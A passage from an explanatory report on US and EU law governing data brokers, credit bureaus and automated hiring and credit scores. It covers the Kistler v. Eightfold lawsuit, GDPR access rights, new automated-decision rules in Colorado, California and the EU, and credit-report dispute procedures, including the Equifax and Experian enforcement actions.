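- Names, addresses, birth dates and similar identifiers would count if an agency had collected them at least partly for consumer reports.

The rule would have brought many of the errors described earlier within the FCRA. Volunteers in the Facebook study rejected almost half of the brokers' attributes about income and assets, and the rule would have covered those describing an income tier even in a marketing file. Kidd would probably have won, since the department did use CLEAR's record for hiring. The change on identifiers would have affected fraud tools that check addresses taken from a credit bureau.

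The CFPB's new leadership withdrew both documents in May 2025. It said a rule was "not necessary or appropriate at this time," citing its changed reading of the FCRA and strong opposition. In withdrawing the guidance, it said it preferred to apply the Act case by case.

Kuehn and colleagues note that the proposal would have removed the intent requirement that courts had long recognised. This criticism of the method is fair, because the appeals courts drew that requirement from the words of the statute, and a regulator would have struggled to defend its removal in court. The case against the circular is weaker, because the circular mostly applied existing definitions to new products. Withdrawing the circular did not change the statute, and a judge can still adopt its reasoning, though it no longer carries the agency's authority.

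### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court on January 20, 2026. Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through web addresses that contained Eightfold's name, and got no interview for either.

Their complaint, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its match scores are consumer reports. It also alleges that Eightfold supplied the scores without getting the employers' promises to follow the FCRA, and that the applicants had no chance to see or dispute them. Because the plaintiffs don't need to prove discrimination, their theory could bring even unbiased hiring scores under consumer reporting law, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

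The plaintiffs also rely on California's unfair competition law and its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975, which covers reports on character, reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living. Federal law reserves the term "investigative" for reports based on interviews with neighbours, friends and associates, but the plaintiffs apply the state act to information that software gathers online. The state act sets minimum damages of $10,000 per person, compared with $100 to $1,000 for each violation under the FCRA provision that the plaintiffs cite, so much more money is at stake if the state act applies.

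Eightfold moved the case to federal court in San Francisco's district on March 2, according to AI CERTs, and in April asked the judge to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software which employers build into their own personnel systems for internal use, and that the software analyses information applicants provide. On this view, Eightfold is not an agency and makes no report to a third party, because the employer is only using a better tool to read its own applications. Mills still described the case as pending on October 1, 2026, and no ruling on the motion seems to be public.

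The part of this defence about applicants' own data depends on disputed facts. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a court might regard applicants as controlling what the software screens if they supplied most of the inputs. But the complaint cites Eightfold's privacy policy, which says that the company builds profiles with data from LinkedIn, GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow. The policy also lists inferences about a person's behaviour, attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so this argument is likely to work better for Eightfold later, if the evidence shows that the scores came from résumés alone.

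The software argument is stronger, because it doesn't depend on where the data came from. A company that sells spreadsheets doesn't evaluate the people whose names its customers type in, so it would make no sense to treat it as an agency. But Eightfold supplies much of the judgement itself. Oracle's match score compares a worker's skills with the employer's own list, while Eightfold's model learned from many employers' past applications, and no single employer could reproduce that from its own files. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in this case, remarked that Desktop Underwriter contained no evaluation of the borrower beyond what the lender or credit bureau had provided. A prediction of someone's next employer is hard to describe that way.

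If their facts hold, the plaintiffs seem to have the better reading of the definitions. Eightfold sells its score for employment decisions, a purpose listed in the FCRA, so it can't use the defence that succeeded for Thomson Reuters and Fannie Mae. But no appeals court has ruled on hiring software of this kind, and Eightfold could argue under the intent test that it never meant to supply anything that counts as a report under the FCRA. A win for the plaintiffs would affect far more than one vendor. Their complaint cites reports that nearly two-thirds of companies with more than 5,000 employees use such software to screen out applicants.

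### Personal data under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to personal data whether a company holds it for advertising, fraud prevention or hiring, so European law has no equivalent of these disputes over purpose. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the GDPR had applied in Georgia, Kidd's false conviction would have been personal data however Thomson Reuters marketed its platform.

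The law also covers predicted attributes. Article 4 defines profiling to include predictions of someone's performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour, which covers most of what brokers and vendors sell. Peter Nowak failed an accountancy exam and asked to see his script, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments on it were his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments about a person as well as facts. A score of 2 out of 5 is also an assessment of a person.

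The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data or what people do in their private lives, and separate rules govern the police. It applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Its special protection against automated decisions covers only decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects.

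The GDPR covers fraud prevention. Under its preamble, preventing fraud is a legitimate reason to process data when strictly necessary, so a company can often build a fraud file without consent. The file is still personal data, and the company has to justify anything it withholds. The UK kept the same definition of personal data after leaving the EU, which helps explain why people can ask Cifas for their own entries.

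### New rules for automated decisions

Colorado, California and the EU have each written rules that apply when software helps to decide something important about a person, so a vendor can't avoid them by denying that it runs a credit bureau.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces a 2024 artificial intelligence law that never took effect. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) used in consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, lending and housing. It places duties on vendors, which it calls developers, and on decision-makers, which it calls deployers. The law can therefore cover an applicant in Colorado however the *Kistler* case is decided.

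California's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies already using it for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on that use. The regulations apply to businesses covered by the state's privacy act, mainly those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians or households. Significant decisions provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, jobs or health care, and don't include showing someone an advertisement.

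California's definition of ADMT covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the company uses the output without human involvement. Employers will probably rely on this condition. A person is involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who opens every application and treats the score as one factor would keep the tool outside the rules. But if the recruiter reads only the 200 highest-scoring applications and rejects the rest, the software seems to have replaced human decision-making for the rest.

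Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. These include recruiting or selecting people, and the entry explicitly covers job screens that filter applications or evaluate candidates. A listed system can avoid the high-risk classification if it performs only a minor task, but not if it profiles people, as systems that produce match scores do. The duties on vendors and decision-makers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027.

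### Where fraud tools are exempt

The same laws are much gentler on fraud tools, though they get there in different ways.

| Law | Applies from | Job screens | Fraud tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA | 1971 | Background reports are covered; match scores are undecided | Covered if the supplier sells them for deciding eligibility |
| GDPR | May 2018 | Covered | Covered, with fraud prevention as a legitimate reason for processing |
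| Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Covered if used in consequential decisions | The Act contains a fraud exclusion |
| California's ADMT regulations | January 1, 2027 for existing uses | Covered unless a person is properly involved | Not excluded as such, but most bank data are exempt |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | December 2, 2027 | High-risk | Financial fraud detection is excluded from the entry on credit scoring |

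Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but it explicitly excludes those that companies use to detect financial fraud. The list doesn't include decisions about opening or keeping a bank account, so a wrong flag that closes an account would usually fall outside it even without the exclusion. A system like Rite Aid's would be treated differently, because the Act has a separate entry for identifying people remotely by their faces.

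California's approach is less direct. Its definition of financial services includes deposit accounts and money transfers, so a fully automated refusal to open an account looks like a significant decision. But the state's privacy act exempts personal information governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and this includes most of what a bank knows about its customers. It also exempts activity to the extent that the FCRA regulates it. Where the ADMT rules apply, a company may leave out of its explanations anything that would weaken its defences against fraud. The rules don't cover an online shoe shop that blocks an order, because selling shoes is not a significant decision.

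Colorado's exclusion will matter most for tools that refuse people without further checks. The state's 2024 law excluded anti-fraud technology that didn't use facial recognition, unless it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. This sensibly distinguished a tool that asks staff to ring the customer, which would have stayed outside the law, from one that turned down a loan, which would have been covered. The 2026 Act isn't yet in force, so no court has had to decide how far its own exclusion goes.

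The need to keep fraud checks secret justifies withholding certain details, as California's rules allow. But it is a poor reason to exempt a whole tool from the law, because honest customers then lose every right the law would have given them.

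## Notice, access and explanation after a refusal

A person cannot correct a record they don't know exists. To correct the error, the furniture customer would have to learn that the bank used a score, that the score drew on a broker's file, and that the file still listed the dismissed lawsuit as open. No single notice under US federal law contains all of this. Some laws require a company to send information before refusing someone, others only afterwards, and many leave the person to ask for it.

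### Job applicants see the report first

The FCRA is stricter with employers than with other decision-makers. An employer that wants a background report must tell the applicant so in a separate document and get written permission. If it then intends to reject the applicant even partly because of the report, it must first send them a copy and a summary of their rights. After the rejection, it must give them a second notice that names the screening company.

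Maria Lopez of Ohio would therefore see the Texas conviction while she could still tell the employer that it belonged to someone else. The Act doesn't specify how long the employer must wait for her answer. Five business days is common, which gives her time to object but may not give the screening company time to check with the court. The employer doesn't have to hold the job open in the meantime. For some transport jobs, an employer that has dealt with an applicant only by post, phone or computer can reject the applicant first and give notice within three business days afterward.

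An employer that finds a false record through its own web search does not have to show it to anyone, because the search is not a consumer report. Applicants will have a federal right to see their match scores only if courts accept the argument in *Kistler*.

### Other refusals come with an agency's address

A bank that turns down a customer because of a ChexSystems report can send its notice after the decision. In the notice, the bank must give the agency's name, address and phone number and explain that the agency did not make the decision. It must also tell the customer that they can request a free copy of their file within 60 days and dispute its contents. If the bank used a credit score, it must include the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered the customer's score, usually no more than four.

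The bank doesn't have to identify the entry that led to the refusal. Suppose a customer's file contains their own unpaid overdraft fee from four years ago and a stranger's bounced cheques. The customer would have to order the file, notice the cheques and guess that they had led to the refusal.

The rule is weaker still when a lender relies on a company that is not a consumer reporting agency. The lender must tell a rejected applicant that they have 60 days to ask in writing about the nature of the information. The lender could answer "your employment history" without naming the company that supplied it. This rule covers only credit, so it doesn't help someone who was refused a bank account or a job.

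### What a file disclosure leaves out

Anyone can ask a consumer reporting agency for their file, whether or not a company has refused them. The agency must disclose everything in the file and, generally, the sources. It must also list who obtained a report on the person for employment in the past two years, or for other purposes in the past year. If the broker in the furniture example were a consumer reporting agency, the customer could use this list to find the other companies that had received the record of the open lawsuit.

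However, the file does not have to include risk scores or other predictors. A separate provision lets people get their credit scores, but it covers only scores that lenders use to predict credit behaviour such as default, so it leaves out most fraud scores. Someone with a high fraud score could receive a file with no errors and no sign of the score. For scores, the Act still falls short of Representative Sullivan's aim that people see what the decision-maker sees.

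Agencies have also left out items that the Act does cover. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion's name-only matching had put a terrorist-list alert on his report. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent one without the alert. It mentioned the alert in a separate letter, which did not include the required summary of his rights.

A jury found that TransUnion had broken the disclosure rules, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that Ramirez was the only class member who could sue over the mailings. There was no evidence that the others had even opened theirs, so they couldn't show that the format had harmed them. The ruling makes disclosure rules hard to enforce through class actions, since people who overlook or never receive information can rarely prove what they would have done with it.

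### The reasons a lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B also require American lenders to give reasons for a refusal. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The reasons must be specific, so it isn't enough to cite "internal standards" or a failure to reach the required score.

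According to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender can't leave out a principal reason just because the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how the factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long a period it had on record.

This would help the woman who moved house if she had applied for a loan. The reason "length of residence" would suggest that the lender had the wrong address, which she could then look for in her credit file. A reason such as "income" would help her less if the lender had bought the figure from a broker whose name she didn't know. Even with a reason, she still needs access to the data to find the error.

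Employers have no comparable federal duty to explain a rejection. Banks also have no such duty when they refuse an ordinary deposit account, because the Act covers only credit.

### Access under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to ask any organisation whether it holds personal data about them and to receive a copy, normally within a month and free of charge. The organisation must also explain why it uses the data, where it got the data if not from the person, and who has received it. In a 2023 case against Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can generally demand the recipients' names, not just categories such as "advertisers".

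The right of access covers scores and inferences, because a predicted attribute is personal data. Companies that obtain data about someone from another source are also supposed to tell that person without being asked, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Brokers with millions of files will probably rely on that exception.

For automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies and regulators disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular result. The Court of Justice ruled on this question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

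### A refused phone contract in Austria

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked for an explanation, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide one. The company challenged the order, and in 2019 a federal court found that it had not given CK enough information. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, the City of Vienna refused because it thought the company had already told CK enough. A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what information the company had to give CK.

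The judges held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in using the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation wouldn't be enough, because few people could follow either. A company also couldn't avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The judges suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

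Suppose a score starts at 100, loses 8 points for each recent address and 20 for an unpaid debt, and must reach 60. An applicant with three addresses and one debt gets 56. The company could truthfully write that the score would have been 64 with two addresses, or that it would have been 76 without the debt. If the addresses are right but the debt belongs to someone else, only the statement about the debt shows the applicant what went wrong. A company that chooses the example could therefore technically comply and still hide the error, so the applicant also needs the list of data.

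Dun & Bradstreet argued that its trade secrets limited what it could disclose. The judges accepted that such secrets deserve protection, but ruled that a company wanting to withhold information on that ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access and decides how much to disclose. They also found that the GDPR didn't permit an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, because those interests have to be weighed in each case.

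CK had to litigate for years over a contract worth €120 a year. The ruling should make later requests easier, but under the GDPR the refused person still has to ask.

Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to an explanation from the decision-maker for people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output. It covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. People can ask for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it, even if a human made the final choice. This would help an applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read their match score. The right depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably can't use it before December 2027. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

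### Inferences and scores in California

In a March 2022 opinion, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded that people could ask a business for the inferences it had generated about them, if the business drew those inferences from personal information and used them to build a profile of the person's characteristics, preferences or abilities. This right covers inferences from public records, even if the business wouldn't have to disclose the records themselves. It doesn't cover an inference used only to complete a delivery postcode, because that creates no profile.

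Under the opinion, a business may keep its algorithm secret, but it must disclose the inferences the algorithm produced about the person unless it can show that an exception applies. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, though they usually give such opinions weight.

California's ADMT regulations add a right specific to automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a person can ask for the purpose of the system, how it processed their information, its specific output about them, and how the business used that output. The business must also give notice before it uses the system, listing the categories of information that affect the output. But this notice is the same for everyone, so a person who is refused must make a request to find out what the system concluded about them.

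### Colorado's notice after an adverse outcome

From January 1, 2027, Colorado requires decision-makers to explain certain adverse outcomes even if the person doesn't ask. If a decision-maker's use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) materially influences the outcome, it must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role within 30 days. This requirement could apply to applicants with low match scores.

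Colorado's Attorney General has to fill in the details through rules. The office filed a draft on August 11, 2026 and took comments until October 26, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the Attorney General adopted a revised version on November 19, but that the rules were not yet final on December 3. The adopted rules keep the 30-day limit and give companies 15 days to answer a request for more information. A court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

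The August and October drafts describe the notices in more detail, though the November wording may differ. The August text, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require specific reasons and, like Regulation B, would not accept a reference to internal policies as one. If an inference contributed to a principal reason, the company would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. In one example, an employer turns someone down because software guessed their socioeconomic status from their past jobs and location, and the notice has to explain this.

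The company would also have to disclose any score that contributed to a principal reason. In another example, a tenant must pay a larger deposit because a system rated their risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The notice would give the score and explain that it came from the tenant's rental history and credit score. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that companies would have to mention missing information that led to the outcome. An applicant could then discover that a parser had dropped one of their jobs, which a list of the data the system used would not reveal.

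The draft does accept "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficiently specific reason, which leaves the person to find out what length of employment the company had on record. But a company couldn't excuse itself by saying that it doesn't understand its software. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that an employer couldn't use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if the vendor was unable to supply the principal reasons for an individual result. Employers therefore have a strong reason to ask for such explanations before buying the software.

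### Naming the broker

The October draft went further on disclosing the source of the data. Crenshaw (2026) describes the draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed several of its provisions. Decision-makers would have to name the brokers, databases, courts and other sources of the data, including those further up the chain. The draft presumed that a decision-maker knows where its vendor gets its information. If a decision-maker did not hold the relevant data, it would have 15 days from a request to list every third party that did, with instructions for contacting each.

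That list would spare the furniture customer most of the work of tracing the wrong data. The Chamber calls it infeasible for companies with many suppliers and wants them to disclose only categories of sources, such as "public records". The statute requires disclosure of the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data, and the Chamber argues that the word "categories" would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. That reading seems strained, because "categories" more naturally refers to categories of data, and a customer told only "public records" would not know whom to contact.

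The Chamber's practical objection is better. A bank may not know where its vendor's broker bought a record, and 15 days is a short time to find out. As a fallback, the Chamber proposes that a company name only its direct supplier. This would be easier to comply with, but the customer would have to question each company in the chain in turn, and the search would end if one didn't reply.

### How much a disclosed score gives away

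Crenshaw also objects to the October draft's requirement that companies disclose final scores and inferences on request. The Chamber would limit disclosure to categories of the underlying data because people could use the scores to reconstruct a proprietary model or evade a fraud check.

Someone who sees enough scores from a simple model can work out how it calculates them. If a score is a starting value plus 20 weighted inputs, a person who submits 21 well-chosen applications and sees the exact scores can calculate every weight. But a genuine applicant sees only one score, which reveals very little about the weights. Instead of withholding scores from everyone, a company could guard against probing by checking identities and limiting repeated requests. Fraud scores are harder to protect this way because criminals with many stolen identities can pass some of those checks.

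The laws also differ over who decides whether a company may withhold trade secrets. Colorado's August draft would let a vendor withhold them from a decision-maker, but the vendor would have to cite its legal authority and provide enough other information to meet its duties. An older rule under the Colorado Privacy Act, printed in Justia's *Code of Colorado Regulations*, exempts businesses from disclosing trade secrets when they give notice of profiling. The EU's approach protects the applicant better because an independent body sees what the company wants to withhold, but it is slow and expensive for a dispute over a small contract.

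### What happens when people ask brokers

People can also ask the brokers themselves. California requires brokers to register with the state, so researchers can test how well they respond. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher who lived in California requested her or his personal data from all 543 registered brokers between late 2024 and early 2025. The team then excluded 89 entries, mostly duplicates and brokers it couldn't reach, leaving 454.

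Of these brokers, 259 (57 percent) responded and 195 (43 percent) never did, although 69 of the 195 had confirmed receiving the request. Only 51.5 percent of all the brokers responded within the legal limit of 45 days. The response rate was 71.5 percent among brokers with an online form and 42.4 percent among those that took requests by email.

Sending the requests took almost ten hours. To confirm the researcher's identity, most brokers wanted only a few details, usually a name and email address, but 45 asked for sensitive information such as a government ID, a selfie or all or part of a Social Security number. Six received the full Social Security number, and four of those never answered. Another 14 brokers replied that they couldn't verify the researcher, half of them almost instantly and without asking for more information.

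Brokers need to do some identity checks before releasing a profile, because sending it to an impostor causes a new harm. One broker that held car insurance records sent a researcher most of a housemate's driving licence number. But a broker can't easily confirm someone's identity when its data about them are wrong. If it lists an old address, a person who gives their current one may fail the check and never see the entry they need to correct.

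Most brokers that responded said they held nothing about the researcher. Only 22 returned anything, and much of it was of little use.

| What the broker sent | Brokers |
|---|---|
| Credit report or car insurance records | 2 |
| Inferences for advertising | 3 |
| A copy of a public LinkedIn profile | 6 |
| Home addresses or website cookie values | 2 |
| Details probably taken from the request itself | 5 |
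| Categories of data only | 3 |
| A history of services provided | 1 |

The inferences contained the same kinds of errors that the audits of marketing profiles found. Two brokers wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish, and some listed several age ranges or contradictory interests for the same person. An access request can therefore expose a wrong attribute, but this one reached only a handful of brokers.

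The figure of 22 may not be typical, because it depends on one person's history. Someone who has lived in California for decades and owns a house would probably get more back. Brokers may also leave out public records and, as van Kempen and colleagues note, data collected more than 12 months earlier, so a reply of "nothing" isn't always false. The response rate is better evidence, since a broker has to answer whether or not it holds any data. At least one broker that ignored the request held some, because its identity quiz had offered the researcher's exact address as an option.

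If brokers that hold data respond at the same 57 percent rate, a person who asks three brokers that hold the same wrong entry has a 92 percent chance of hearing from at least one, but only a 19 percent chance of hearing from all three. The person would probably learn of the error but not of every company that sells it. Under the Chamber's proposal to name only direct suppliers, a person who needed replies from two brokers in turn to find the original source would succeed only about a third of the time at that rate.

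*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026), a second study, examined the request process and the figures brokers must publish about it. The researchers read the privacy policies of all 522 brokers registered in 2025, before and after a July reporting deadline. Only 9 percent published everything the law requires, and 45 percent published no request figures.

The team also examined the request pages of 250 brokers, chosen to represent the registry. It found that 43 percent did not offer all six rights in California's privacy law, although 92 percent let people ask what data the broker held. Many made requests harder than necessary. Forty-three percent required separate or repeated forms for the same information, 20 percent asked for sensitive or hard-to-find details, and 10 percent had broken links or invalid contact details. In the worst case, a request to stop the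 sale of data involved eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.

Brokers that publish figures report fulfilling 73 percent of requests to know what data they hold. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 57 percent response rate in the earlier test, because brokers that publish figures are probably more careful than the rest and nobody has checked their counts.

Few people ask data brokers what they have collected about them. Among brokers that published figures for 2024, the median broker received ten such requests, compared with 30,265 requests to stop selling data. Services that send requests in bulk may explain part of the difference, but most people also have no reason to ask a company they have never heard of. Since 2026, Californians have been able to use a state website to send a single deletion request to every registered broker. The site handles deletions and opt-outs but not requests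 to see the data, so a person who wants to see it first must still write to each broker separately.

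## Correcting a record, a score or a prediction

Once the furniture customer has found the entry about the dismissed lawsuit, he or she should be able to prove easily that it is incomplete, because the court's register shows how the case ended. The bank's risk score is harder to correct, because software calculated it from many entries. A prediction that the customer will default next year is harder still, because there is nothing yet to check it against. The law has detailed procedures for correcting records, a few disputed rules about scores, and very little on predictions.

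### A dispute under the FCRA

Suppose a credit bureau lists a $400 phone bill as unpaid, although the customer paid it. He can dispute the entry for free by post, by phone or online, and attach his receipt. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) with Equifax sets out what the FCRA then requires. The bureau has five business days to notify the furnisher, here the phone company, and must pass on all the relevant information the customer sent. It must complete a reasonable reinvestigation within 30 days, or 45 if he sends more relevant information during that time. It then has five business days to send him the result and his revised report.

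The bureau must correct or delete an entry that turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or that it can't verify. The consumer therefore wins the dispute if the company that supplied the entry has lost its records. If the company insists that the consumer owes the money and the bureau accepts this, the consumer can add a short statement, which the bureau must include or summarise in later reports. The statement probably won't affect an automated score, though a loan officer might read it.

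The law student Cristina Pullen points out that neither the bureau nor the furnisher has to take a consumer's word, which is hard on people who pay in cash or have lost their papers. She also notes that furnishers must send their corrections to the agencies they supply, so it makes sense to complain to the phone company as well as the bureau, as the CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises. If the phone company doesn't fix its records, it may send the same error again.

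In the FTC's 2012 study of credit reports, almost four in five people who filed a dispute had their data changed. But they had first gone through their reports with researchers, so they probably made better complaints than most.

### Inside a credit bureau

Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month, and the CFPB found that it does so almost entirely by machine. Most go through e-OSCAR, a system that Equifax owns jointly with three other agencies. Equifax sends the furnisher one or two numeric codes for the general type of complaint, sometimes a line of text, and any documents. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code meaning that the entry is accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it. Equifax follows the vast majority of these replies without reviewing them.

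The consumer's own account of the problem is easily lost. People who complain online can choose only from descriptions that correspond to less than a quarter of the available codes. Equifax rejected credible documents for faults such as showing only part of an account number, and didn't tell people what it would accept. Its staff did not look at most of the documents people uploaded, which broke company policy. It told some people by letter that it had both verified and deleted the same entry. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

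Merged files are a particular problem for this procedure. If the code indicates only that the consumer disputes a debt, the phone company may look up the account and truthfully confirm that somebody owes the money. That doesn't explain why a stranger's debt was in the consumer's file, which is what the consumer wanted to know.

Some automation is unavoidable at this volume. If a person spent ten minutes on every dispute, Equifax would need about 800 full-time workers. The order instead requires rules that flag illogical replies, closer review of repeated disputes, and statistics that show which furnishers fail to investigate properly. This seems a sensible compromise, since a paid receipt that contradicts the furnisher's reply needs a human reader much more than a routine update does.

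### The case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian over similar practices on January 7, 2025. According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the main complaint is that Experian routinely does no more than forward disputes to furnishers and follow their replies, even when it has evidence that a furnisher is unreliable.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc* (2025), a ruling on Experian's first attempt to have the case dismissed, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California quotes allegations that the company failed to forward more than two million disputes within five business days between January 2018 and October 2021. Experian also allegedly accepted replies that made no sense, such as an overdue balance larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment dated a month after the customer had paid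 off the loan.

Experian also allegedly deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts over about a year instead of investigating them. Deletion can hurt a person who disputes only one late payment on an old credit card, because it can remove ten years of punctual payments along with the mistake.

Much of the litigation has been about timing. The judge twice dismissed claims as too old but let the CFPB amend them. The two sides had agreed to suspend the time limit, but the agreement named Experian Holdings, not the company the CFPB sued. In October 2025 the judge allowed the amended claims to go ahead. Experian then denied any wrongdoing and asked for a jury trial, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025). The parties were still exchanging evidence in mid-2026, and no verdict or settlement seems to be public. *Looking Ahead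 to 2026* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the CFPB dropped six other cases with FCRA claims but kept this one.

A consumer who sues over a careless investigation must first show that the disputed information was inaccurate. In its May 2025 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that the CFPB doesn't have to, because it enforces the procedure in the public interest. The CFPB can therefore use a furnisher's nonsensical reply as evidence even if nobody can now establish what the consumer owed.

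### Deleted entries that come back

Suppose the customer wins and the bureau deletes the $400 debt. The phone company then sells its unpaid accounts, including his, to a debt collector, which reports the debt under its own name. Under the FCRA, the bureau can restore a deleted entry only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must tell the consumer within five business days of restoring it.

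A bureau can apply these rules only if it recognises the entry. Equifax normally kept a hidden trace of deleted items so that it could block them, but the CFPB found that the block worked only when certain fields matched exactly or almost exactly. A deleted debt could therefore return if a new collector reported it. The problem here was strict matching, whereas in the Maria Lopez example a loose matching rule put a stranger's conviction in her file. The CFPB alleges that Experian's matching also fails when a new furnisher reports an old debt.

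A person in this position has to start again, and repeated complaints can count against them. Equifax presumed a dispute was frivolous if the person had made more than two about the same item within 90 days without new information, and it had no good way to check whether its own mistake had caused the repeat disputes. For some people, disputing added to the damage. In March 2022, a coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed collection debts in 46,400 files, and the company took until at least November to remove the duplicates.

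### The accuracy duty and the wrong scores

Whenever an agency prepares a report, the FCRA requires it to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person, even if no one has complained. This is a duty of care, so an agency can issue a wrong report without breaking the law if its procedures were reasonable. But even a faithfully copied record can count as inaccurate if its presentation is misleading, and a lawsuit listed without its dismissal seems a good example.

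The duty clearly covers records, and Equifax's 2022 coding error tested whether it also covers scores. On March 17, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. Some scoring models use facts that depend on the date, and the new code gave them a fixed date instead of the current one. Suppose a woman last missed a payment in January 2020. In March 2022, a model should count 26 months since then. If the code had fixed the date at June 2020, the model would have counted five months and lowered her score for a recent missed payment.

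The error lasted about three weeks. The CFPB reports that, by Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax told the press that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more, according to The Washington Times (2022). The two figures are compatible if some of those shifts were upward.

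Equifax (2022) said that the information in people's credit reports had not changed, so the woman had no wrong entry to dispute. Her only legal claim was that Equifax had calculated her score carelessly.

People who had applied for loans during those weeks sued. Equifax asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that credit scores fall outside the relevant parts of the FCRA (Manins, 2023, *Equifax Asks Ga. Judge To End Credit Scores Class Action*). This argument has some merit, because it isn't obvious what an accurate score would be. A score is a company's assessment of a person, and two sound models can score the same file differently.

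In September 2023 Judge Leigh Martin May let the main claim proceed. Maatman, Riley and McCormack (2023), in *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*, explain that the precedents Equifax cited concerned correctly reported but allegedly misleading scores. Those precedents offered little support for a company that had miscalculated the scores. Equifax also argued that it couldn't have been reckless, because it was already replacing the old system. The judge thought the replacement might instead show that Equifax knew the system was out of date.

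The case also shows that a score can be wrong by the standard of the company's own model, regardless of whether the model itself is sound. Equifax recalculated the affected scores with the corrected code and compared them with those it had sold. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) defines the class using this comparison.

The judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement on August 17, 2026. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that the class includes about four million people and that the plaintiffs call the settlement the largest class settlement ever under the FCRA. A hearing on final approval is due on January 22, 2027, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* by Gibbs Mura, one of the firms representing the class.

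If everyone claimed, $100 million would come to $25 each before legal fees. If fees and costs took a third and one person in ten claimed, each claimant would get about $167. The class includes anyone whose reported score or attribute differed, so people whose scores rose can claim too. Such a broad class is cheap to administer but gives little to somebody who paid a higher mortgage rate for years.

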